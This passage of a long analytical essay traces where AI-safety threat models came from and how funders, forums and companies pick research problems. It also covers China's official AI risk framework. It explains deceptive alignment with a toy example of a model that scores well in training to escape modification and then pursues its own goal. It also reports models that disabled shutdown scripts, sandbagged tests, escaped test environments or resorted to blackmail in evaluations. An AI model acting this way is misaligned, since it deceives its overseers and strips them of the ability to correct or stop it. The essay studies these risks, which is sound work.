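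Testing would usually reveal a mismatch of this kind, but not in the case of deceptive alignment, which the paper illustrates with a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, while the model's internal objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and the trainers can change the model only after the first two. The model has all this information.

1. If the model goes to B during training, the trainers change its objective, and it goes to A from then on. It reaches B once.
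2. If it goes to A in both training rounds, the trainers see a perfect score and leave it alone.
3. It can then go to B in the three remaining rounds, which is the better result by its own objective.

An aligned model would therefore behave well in training, and so would a misaligned model if it could work out its situation.

Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The model's objective must extend beyond the current round, or it gains nothing by waiting. It must have some representation of the objective its trainers are selecting for, or it can't imitate a model that has that objective. And it must expect the threat of modification to end, or it would never switch to pursuing its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. In 2019 they had an argument and a toy example, but no trained system that behaved this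 way. They presented the extreme case as a form of Bostrom's treacherous turn, described in terms of ordinary machine learning.

### Christiano's two failures

In March 2019 Christiano, then at OpenAI, posted *What failure looks like* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He thought the popular picture, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everybody, was probably wrong. He offered two alternatives and said none of his concerns were new.

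In the slow failure, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find out which ones win votes, but a voter can't learn by trial and error whether the candidate would help to create the society he wants. Machine learning widens this gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Police forces drive down complaints and raise the public's sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect. People do get richer for a while, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

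The sudden failure, which Christiano calls "going out with a bang", starts from how training selects systems. A system that seeks influence will score well, because scoring well is how a system gains influence. If developers reward systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for influence-seeking systems too. People fix the small failures they notice, which may leave them without a clear warning. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Those failures put other systems under conditions they never met in training, and more of them fail. By this time people depend on the systems too heavily to recover. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

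Later posts that link to *What failure looks like* include the curricula of two training programmes, AGI Safety Fundamentals and MATS, and a 2025 list of technical research that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund.

### From arguments to company thresholds

None of these texts is mainly about people who use AI to do harm. FHI focused on systems that go wrong without human malice, but in 2017 it held a workshop on malicious use, which led to a widely read 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues. That report is the closest thing to a founding text for the cyberattack threat model. The weapons misuse model has no equally clear starting point and took its present form in company policies.

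METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 that companies publish such policies, with thresholds for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first that September. People who already worked on AI safety had started both organisations. METR began as a project of Christiano's research centre, and Anthropic's co-founders included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who were both lead authors on *Concrete Problems*.

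The thresholds can be quite precise. OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons specify who a model could help and what that person could make. The "High" level describes a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The "Critical" level includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

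The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the policies of twelve companies. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattack if Cohere's entry on malware counts. Six cover automated AI research. Only four cover loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication (a model copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running). More policies therefore cover a danger with no founding text than cover the one that led to the field's founding.

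Loss of control has been receiving more attention. Google had only an exploratory approach to deceptive reasoning until September 2025, when it expanded its framework to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. In April 2026 it added lower warning levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner. Anthropic's 2026 policy covers sabotage by AI systems, which the version METR compared did not.

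The policies have also spread to other countries, and a company's location is evidently a poor guide to which risks it lists. Naver in South Korea lists loss of control and biochemical weapons, and G42 in the United Arab Emirates lists biological threats and cyberattack. Two companies, Cohere in Toronto and Nvidia in Silicon Valley, include unlawful discrimination.

The table below gathers the origins.

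| Threat model | First full statement | Place and employer | Main funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control through a wrong goal | *Superintelligence* (2014), after Bostrom's 2003 chapter | Oxford; FHI | James Martin's school at Oxford |
| Accidents from badly specified objectives | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Bay Area; Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley, OpenAI | Employers, with a Future of Life Institute grant for Christiano |
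| Loss of control through deceptive alignment | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Berkeley, with ties to Oxford; MIRI | MIRI |
| Loss of control across society, slow or sudden | *What failure looks like*, 2019 | San Francisco; OpenAI | None named |
| Cyberattack | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Oxford workshop; FHI and many others | No single funder |
| Weapons misuse | No single text; company thresholds from 2023 | Bay Area; Anthropic, then other companies | The companies |
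| Automated AI research | I. J. Good, 1965, as machines that design ever better machines | England; Atlas Computer Laboratory and Trinity College, Oxford | None named |

Christiano's slow failure is the only entry without some counterpart in the companies' thresholds. None of the twelve policies has a threshold for a society that gradually loses control while its statistics improve, though companies do test for the failure described in the other half of the same widely taught post.

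### Two proposals that did not become standard

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had joined FHI in 2011. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) came from the same institute as Bostrom's book and disputed that book's central picture of advanced AI. Drexler argued that researchers had borrowed an idealised model of a human decision-maker and assumed that advanced AI would fit it. He proposed to start instead from the fact that AI systems are products of research and development that perform tasks. A translation system could draw on extensive knowledge of the world and translate better than any person while having no goal beyond translating the text it was given.

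He called the result Comprehensive AI Services. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it piece by piece, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Progress could become extremely fast without any single system rewriting itself. Companies could still build agents that pursue broad goals, but wouldn't need them to get the benefits of superintelligence. Drexler warned that such services could still empower bad actors, make dangerous agents easier to build and produce "seductive and addictive" applications.

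The AI safety community listened to Drexler. He presented *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) at another workshop in Puerto Rico that January. Nine days later, a researcher who had discussed the model with him several times published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which called the ideas "well worth engaging with", but the researcher remained sceptical of many of the conclusions. Sandberg calls Drexler's report influential and thinks it anticipated much of what followed. Large language models have since complicated Drexler's expectation of many specialised systems, because one general model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions.

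The single agent with its own goals remained the standard picture of loss of control. But when companies set thresholds for automated AI research, they describe systems that take over the work of a research staff. This resembles one part of Drexler's proposal more than it resembles Bostrom's machine improving its own source code, though it doesn't prove that the companies got the idea from Drexler.

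In 2020, Andrew Critch, at Berkeley, and David Krueger, then a researcher in Montreal, made a different complaint in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). They divided the problem by how many people or groups direct how many AI systems: one directing one, one directing many, many directing one, and many directing many. Most alignment research addressed the first case. Critch and Krueger argued that solving it would not be enough, because the world would contain many systems whose many owners had conflicting interests. They reviewed 29 research directions and considered how each might also do harm.

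Critch and Krueger already had ties to the field. Critch had worked at MIRI, Amodei and colleagues had thanked Krueger for comments on *Concrete Problems*, and ARCHES was about human extinction. But the report did not displace the picture of one developer trying to align one system. Critch tried again in 2021 with a forum post, "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", titled in reply to Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like". In its main scenario, automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, each serving its own shareholders, until together they use up resources that people need to live. Christiano replied that this looked to him more like a failure to align the individual systems.

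Their disagreement affects what a safety team should test. If Christiano is right, a developer who aligns each model properly has dealt with most of the danger, but if Critch is right, every model could pass its tests and the combination could still be fatal. The company policies fit Christiano's view better, perhaps because a company can examine its own model before release but can't examine an economy full of other companies' models. None of the twelve policies lists failures among many systems as a separate category.

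## How forums, funders and employers select research problems

Drexler and Critch both found readers in the core community, but neither's picture of the danger became standard. To shape a field, a threat model also needs funders to pay for research on it and employers to hire people to do it. Selection is the process by which a few of the many proposed dangers get readers, money and jobs. The others are usually ignored rather than opposed. Forum users scroll past them, or no mentor offers a project on them, and the people who proposed them work on something else.

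Every field filters ideas in some such way, and many ideas deserve to fail. Filtering becomes a problem when the people doing it all make the same mistakes. Suppose five funders each have an even chance of overlooking a good proposal. All five will overlook it about 3% of the time if they judge it independently, but half the time if they all follow one person's advice.

### Votes and invitations

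On LessWrong, readers vote posts and comments up or down. Users call the total "karma", and the front page favours recent posts with high karma. Votes count for more when they come from people who have earned more karma through their own writing, so already popular writers have the most influence over what others see.

Votes depend partly on timing. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, invited users of the Effective Altruism Forum to post proposals as comments on *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*. One user guessed that most people didn't read and vote all the way down the page. Another pointed out that the most upvoted comment was also the oldest. After the judges announced the winners, somebody remarked that karma correlated weakly with the awards. These are casual observations about a single thread, but they describe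 a plausible problem in which early votes keep a comment near the top of the page, where it collects more votes.

Careful readers can also mislead one another if they see earlier verdicts before giving their own. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. Several people each draw three marbles in private, then announce in turn which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three announce red, and the fourth has drawn two blues and a red. She knows the first person drew at least two reds. Adding that draw to her own gives either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so red is already the better guess. The second announcement makes red slightly more likely. She learns very little from the third, because that person would have said red anyway. She therefore announces red, as does everyone after her.

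The whole group can end up wrong even when the marbles they drew, taken together, pointed to the right answer. Economists call this an information cascade. Groups in laboratory experiments do waste information in roughly this way, though some people trust their own draw, which helps those who come later. Forum users have an advantage over the marble drawers because they can read the argument as well as the vote count, though not all of them will do so before voting.

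The Alignment Forum also restricts who can post. Anyone can read it, but a new member must first gain "significant trust" from existing members. Transformer reports that the suggested way to gain it is by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and that working on alignment for a living is not enough. A robotics engineer in Chengdu or a hospital statistician in Nairobi could qualify, but only by writing at length for an audience outside their own profession.

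Many safety researchers don't write for outsiders either. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. They said they were busy, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, or "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." He also warned LessWrong's users that some of the site's claims made established academics see them as being at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but are very confident.

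### Advice, training and prizes

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, and her co-authors, examines how this community recruits and sustains itself. It begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. By then the community has influenced most of the student's big career decisions.

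Ahmed's team describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four sites where this community works: online community-building (forums and career advice), AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that community-building and research reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is near can make a topic seem urgent, and newcomers can then win prize money for writing about it.

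Forecasts also affect grants. Coefficient Giving now has a team that works only on what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. A team planning for that horizon will rarely prioritize harms that build slowly.

The study describes one community qualitatively and deliberately leaves out parallel ones, so it can show how the filters work but not whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other young field. AI ethics has filters too, as the study's own publication shows. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue in which it appeared, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had collected papers about power in AI that were struggling to get published. Earlier reviewers had found such papers too negative or too sweeping about the community they described. The contributors then reviewed one another's work.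 The editors are proud of that process, and it may well have improved the papers, but critics object to a similar process on the Alignment Forum.

Prizes and grants also bring in people from outside the field. Ahmed told Hendrix that Future Fund money sometimes freed a computer science professor from teaching for a semester, and that recipients thought of it as just another grant and didn't ask what project it served. Metcalf describes a funnel that pulls scientists and policy specialists into one ideology. Ahmed's example could also mean that professors who take the money without adopting the donor's outlook bring a different one into the field.

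Career advice selects for people who are already committed to AI safety. *Building the field of AI safety*, a guide to jobs in recruiting and training others, asks for no particular credentials but calls dedication to the cause "critical", because committed people find it easier to inspire others. It also warns that these jobs offer fairly weak career capital outside AI safety. Both points give someone who thinks the subject matters but doubts its standard threat models a reason to look elsewhere. It makes sense to want committed recruiters, but as a result, people who already accept the case for the work will probably choose the next recruits.

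Training programmes then teach these newcomers what to work on. MATS, one of the two programmes whose curricula link to *What failure looks like*, pairs early-career researchers with mentors, so the choice of mentors strongly influences which problems they take up. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 it was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. According to Transformer, a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for MATS, ARENA and many similar programmes.

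### A funder that names the problems

Funders can wait for proposals or announce what they want. Coefficient Giving took the second approach in September 2026, when it opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. According to the project's home page, there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", and visitors could solve one. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors to deal with failures. The funder is also recruiting talent scouts and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

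The grants range from $200,000, for exploring an idea, to more than $200 million, for building or expanding an organisation. One donor could therefore fund a founder from a rough plan through to a sizeable institution.

Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists the projects that the funder most wants to see, each endorsed by one of its grantmakers. The list isn't meant to be complete, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* encourages founders to pitch a better idea. Founders have much less freedom to choose which danger to work on, because the funder manages volume by automatically filtering out proposals "not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI".

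The researcher who wants to test hospital chatbots on patients who mix two languages would not meet that condition, even if her methods were good and her work could help many patients. Her proposal might be accepted if she recast it as a study of what happens when all of a country's hospitals depend on one model. But that is a different question, and she might never test the chatbots on the patients she set out to study.

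She might do better with another part of the same organisation. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving funding call on global health and wellbeing, totalling $10–30 million. Its topics include help for poorer countries whose workers lose jobs to AI, and the data systems and regulation needed to bring AI-enabled medical advances to people who now lack them. The funder therefore recognises dangers outside the standard list, but it pays for work on them through a separate programme whose whole budget is about the size of one of Tailwind's larger grants.

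Grantmakers tend to attribute gaps in the field to a shortage of applicants. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, including policy work in "many important but currently neglected countries". That may be true, but people read past grants and current calls before they decide what to propose. Someone whose problem has never appeared in either may conclude that applying is pointless, and funders would not know that a proposal had been withheld.

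More donors would help less than it seems if they all rely on the same judgement. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, with most of that money waiting on "a tiny number" of advisers.

At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder approved $10 million towards an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Requiring fewer approvals gives each grantmaker's view of the dangers more weight, but it also lets one enthusiast back an odd idea that a committee would have turned down.

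Some smaller funders judge projects separately. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Manifund, an open platform whose regrantors (people who give away other donors' money) decide independently and can pay out within days. Another fund gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. Grants of that size can support a researcher testing an unfashionable threat model for a year, but they aren't enough to build a laboratory.

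### What employers publish

Employers influence which problems get studied when they assign staff and again when they decide what staff may publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined the published research that results from both decisions. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The study used a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the study credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

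Company safety research was mostly about alignment and testing, which usually happen before a model's release. University research gave far more attention to ethics and bias. Company research also reached more readers, since company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for keywords about how people use AI and what goes wrong after release. These appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The percentages are shares of all papers on generative AI, including many unrelated to safety. The table shows the five largest topics, after the adjustment for authorship.

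| Topic | University papers (of 3,578) | Company papers (of 1,527) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

Universities wrote about medicine and misinformation nearly three times as often as companies did, relative to their output. Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities, and both groups almost ignored flattery and persuasion. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Commercial pressure can't be the whole reason for this omission, since university papers left out the same topics.

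The keywords are also imprecise. The study lists "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance" as its medical terms, so it may have missed papers that mentioned only patients. The behaviour category includes reward hacking, one of the core community's founding problems, so it is an odd measure of what that community overlooks.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. The counts can't separate these two causes because they often favour the same research. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is safer by most accounts and easier to sell. The counts also leave out research that companies don't publish.

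Publication review keeps some research private. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their control over what staff could publish from about 2022, as they turned their research into products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not scientific quality. He said the review affected which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may not release.

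This filter is very hard to measure because a researcher who gives up an idea in advance leaves no rejected paper behind. The evidence for it is testimony, and accounts of OpenAI differ by period. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspects that would be harder now. Strauss and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's published research fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggest competition with other companies and the move into products as likely reasons.

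### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. It became very popular among safety researchers, and people disagree about why. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, an employer and some funders chose a research method for a large part of the field.

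Academics who work on language processing also complained that eager trainees ignored the established conferences and so kept rediscovering old methods. But some of these academics took up the subject themselves. In 2024 Naomi Saphra, then at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a wry explanation: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

The threat model itself is another possible explanation. Anyone who takes deceptive alignment seriously will treat good behaviour in tests as weak evidence, so looking inside the model is an obvious next step. Anthropic's leaders and a student in Berkeley could have reached that conclusion independently. If so, the field chose its method because of a danger it had already decided to focus on.

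In late 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, according to Transformer. A leading employer can evidently move away from a fashionable method, but this doesn't settle why the method became fashionable, because both explanations are consistent with people changing their minds when results disappoint. A better test would compare funding decisions with the results available to funders at the time. Without that comparison, Hendrycks's explanation remains plausible for part of the surge, though it concerns how researchers study one danger more than why they chose that danger over others.

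### The defence of a close network

Transformer, which published the article that reports much of this, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor. The article criticizes at length how much the field depends on that donor, which is some evidence that the money doesn't silence critics. But it is only one article, and readers don't see the ones that editors reject.

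The best argument for the network is that a few private donors and companies funded alignment research when government science agencies had little interest in it. Without them, even the small, insular field of 2010 probably would not have existed. In its early years, DeepMind also gave alignment researchers time and resources that universities did not.

Forums are also faster than conferences. A researcher who posts a result on a forum may get detailed comments while they are still useful. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Peer review in computer science also has problems. So many overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT that one of the main machine-learning conferences has formally condemned the practice.

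Trust saves time as well. When choosing members for a new team, the independent researcher Alex Altair found it much easier to deal with people he already knew than to vet "a random person". But trusting a colleague is different from checking her results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that nine properly discussed their own limitations, but none cited a replication, an outside audit or an independent attempt to break its central claim. One person did the coding, and with so small a sample the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%.

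Transformer quotes researchers who worry that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its users, could repeat a mistake made in ape language experiments fifty years ago. Committed scientists read too much into what their animals did. The quoted researchers see a similar risk in scheming studies because a small set of overlapping authors writes most of them. They want better evidence because they take scheming seriously.

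People also move between the organisations that select research problems. The testing organisation METR has hired researchers from frontier companies and former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Such moves are common in a small profession, and METR gains from their experience. But a researcher who takes a proposal to a funder, then a careers adviser, then a testing organisation may get three opinions from people who formed their views together.

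### When everyone shares the same results

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) showed that sharing results quickly can keep a close network from finding the truth, even when everyone in it is honest and reasons well. The paper adapts a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal in which researchers choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher uses the method that currently looks better to her, then updates her belief from her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Work on the old method provides no evidence about the new one, so if everyone returns to the old method, the new one never gets another trial.

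Suppose six groups are testing method B against method A, which works half the time. Each group's belief about B's success rate is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which behaves like a record of *a* successes and *b* failures. The group's estimate of that rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). All six start at Beta(6, 5), an estimate of 6/11, or about 0.545. This is higher than A's rate of 0.5, so they all try B. Each runs ten trials. Group 1 has 3 successes, and the other five have 5 each.

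- If all the groups share their results, each sees 28 successes and 32 failures. Adding these to the starting belief gives Beta(34, 37), and the estimate falls to 34/71, or 0.479. All six drop B.
- If the groups form a ring and each sees only its two neighbours, groups 3, 4 and 5 never see group 1's bad run. They see 15 successes and 15 failures, which gives Beta(21, 20) and an estimate of 21/41, or 0.512. They carry on with B. Groups 1, 2 and 6 do see the bad run, stand at 19/41 (0.463), and drop it.

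Suppose B works 55% of the time. Groups that share everything will give it up permanently after the first round if they get 29 or fewer successes in 60 trials, which happens a little under one time in five. In the ring, group 2 still sees group 3's new trials, and with average luck it returns to B after four more rounds. But if B is the worse method, the ring wastes those rounds.

Zollman's simulations showed the same trade-off between reliability and speed. Over 10,000 runs of each network, researchers arranged in a ring found the better method more often than researchers who all saw one another's results, but they took much longer. When he tried every possible network of three to six researchers, the networks with fewer connections were generally more reliable.

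Zollman's result is easy to overstate. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations over a much wider range of conditions. Zollman had set the better method's success rate at 50.1%, against 50% for the old one. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over a fully connected network fell below two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as the community grew. With 100 researchers, the ring always got the right answer but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the fully connected network got it 99.12% of the time and took 20.

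Sparse networks therefore help only with hard problems, where there are few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the methods. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner went further in a 2016 preprint, calling reduced contact "a robustly poor recommendation". Zollman now accepts that the benefit depends on how hard the problem is. He adds that experiments with people have sometimes found the same benefit, and that keeping people apart can also polarise them.

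Rosenstock and colleagues point out that there are better remedies than hiding data, such as having some researchers who are slow to change their minds. In the example, a seventh group might start at Beta(60, 50). Its first estimate would also be 0.545, but with ten times the weight. After seeing all 60 trials, its estimate would fall to 88/170, or 0.518, and it would keep testing B despite knowing the unfavorable results. A funder could get the same effect by paying one team to work on an unpopular threat model for several years.

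Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner have studied communities in which some members only want to sway the others. In such communities, more contact helps because honest results can outweigh the slanted ones. If companies publish mainly what flatters them, safety researchers outside those companies have good reason to stay in close touch with one another.

The core community is small and has little data, so it meets at least two of the conditions for a hard problem. The fit is loose, however, because a threat model has no success rate. Researchers can't run repeated trials of loss of control and count how often it happens. Navaie notes that they can't ethically test to failure when failure might be catastrophic, so they depend on sparse and indirect evidence. In the example, every trial adds one to a or one to b, but when a laboratory successfully trains a small model to hide a goal, researchers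 may disagree about how much they can infer about ordinary models, or whether they can infer anything. A clean test result is just as ambiguous if a deceptive model would have produced it too.

Threat models also don't compete the way two treatments do. Loss of control and bad medical advice can both be real dangers, and a researcher who leaves one for the other hasn't shown that the first is harmless. Another type of model in Zollman's survey fits better. In it, researchers search a landscape of possible options for the highest point. If the landscape is rugged, a group that starts out together can settle on a low hill and never find a higher one, so it helps to spread out. This model still assumes that researchers can measure how high they are, which for threat models would mean agreeing on how much harm each line of work prevents.

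In Zollman's model, researchers stay trapped because the evidence stops when the research does. With AI, some evidence emerges without research. Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits against the companion service Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. The plaintiffs drew attention to a danger that none of the papers on behaviour in the study had addressed. Other harms are less likely to reach a court. If a hospital chatbot sends a woman with chest pain home, she may never learn that the software was at fault, and nobody else will unless somebody is studying its advice.

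## China: safety and security as one concern

One official list in China includes a chatbot that invents medical facts, a leak of patients' records and a model that deceives its testers. All three threaten *anquan*, a Chinese word that means both "safety" and "security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, renders it as "safety/security" in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

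English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from attackers. Chinese writers can use one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, though the two names would have been the same in Chinese. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a study of AI governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, notes the change but leaves the new name in English.

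Using one word for safety and security doesn't have to mean treating them as one set of risks. German uses *Sicherheit* for both, and German engineers still distinguish accidents from attacks. In China, though, the same institutions also handle both. Many of the country's AI standards come from TC260, a national cybersecurity committee. The director of Shanghai AI Lab chairs the committee's AI safety working group. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and an information security evaluation centre. A group with these members could easily discuss banned content and stolen data together with models that don't follow instructions.

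### The official framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 publishes the best-known official catalogue of AI risks. The first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), came out in September of that year, and the committee has issued a new one every September since. The current edition is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of its release on September 14, lists research institutes and companies among the drafters, who worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator.

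No version of the framework is law. In a state television interview published in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. He added that companies that follow it may win more trust from customers.

The framework sorts risks by where they come from:

- **Inherent risks** come from defects in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. They include invented answers, biased decisions, poisoned training data and leaks of personal information.
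- **Application risks** arise when people use AI badly or maliciously, or give it too much freedom to act. They include cyberattacks, robots that injure someone and software agents with more authority than they need.
- **Derivative risks** are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. At the extreme, AI could escape human control.

The first class alone mixes concerns that English-speaking researchers usually keep apart. It lists biased algorithms, which they would assign to AI ethics, a few lines away from models that hide their abilities from testers. It also includes training data that leads a model to produce illegal information, and foreign export controls that can cut off a country's supply of chips and software. The lists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the European Commission include nothing like export controls, which a drafter in Beijing has a more obvious reason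 to include than one in San Francisco.

The table shows how the framework has changed. The table's wording on loss of control for the first two versions comes from The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

| Version | Main additions | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Inherent and application risks | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
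| 2.0, September 2025 | Derivative risks, including effects on jobs and ethics; principles for trustworthy AI | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Separate categories for agents and for robots; an appendix on managing agents | Models already deceive testers and resist instructions; AI shows signs of improving itself |

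Version 2.0 also said more about open models, which anyone can download and modify. It warned that such models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but its remedy was little more than a call for better assessment. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found the remedy unsatisfying but the admission of risk significant, since Chinese companies release so many open models. The commentary also points out that Version 2.0 predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour, whereas the first version had mentioned labour only briefly and ambiguously.

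Version 3.0 is mainly about agents. Wen traces this to late 2025, when models went from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their online actions began to have offline effects. TC260 identifies four groups of agent risks. An agent can misuse its identity or permissions, plan badly, use tools that somebody has tampered with, or store false or stolen information in its memory. If the hospital chatbot in the earlier example could also order drugs, it would need a separate check for each of these risks.

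A box in the framework describes "unintended autonomous behaviour". Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. In 2024 the framework placed such behaviour in a scenario about future AI. Version 3.0 keeps that scenario among the derivative risks, but it also lists deception and disobedience alongside hallucination as faults of existing models.

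The box attributes these cases only to industry reports. CAICT's governance study describes similar cases and gives sources, several of them American. It cites a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials, and one by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs. Some of the evidence that alarms Chinese officials therefore comes from the Bay Area, though more has since come from Chinese models.

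On automated AI research, the preface says that AI is beginning to optimise itself and improve recursively, a trend it calls "self-accelerating". It calls for people to watch whether the trend's speed and direction outrun human foresight and control. Two pages later, the document names innovation and development as the first priority, and it doesn't propose slowing anything down.

### CAICT's ranking

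In November 2025, CAICT suggested a way to rank the dozens of risks in the catalogue. In a separate report, summarised in AI Safety in China, it judged each risk by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved.

| Priority | Example | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | None given | High | High | Already present in current systems |
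| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Fairly low | High | High |
| Medium to low | Loss of control of artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term | Low |
| Low | Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage | Varies | Varies | Low |

A chatbot that leaks information therefore ranks above loss of control. The bad medical advice in the hospital example would probably rank higher still, because the technology exists and its errors can kill people.

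Many people in the core community would accept every entry in the table but dispute the order. Suppose a data leak has a 90% chance of happening and does one unit of harm, while loss of control has a one in 10,000 chance and does a million units. The expected harm is 0.9 units from the leak and 100 from loss of control, so ranking by expected harm puts loss of control first. CAICT evidently didn't rank risks this way. It treated low likelihood and immature technology as reasons to deal with a risk later.

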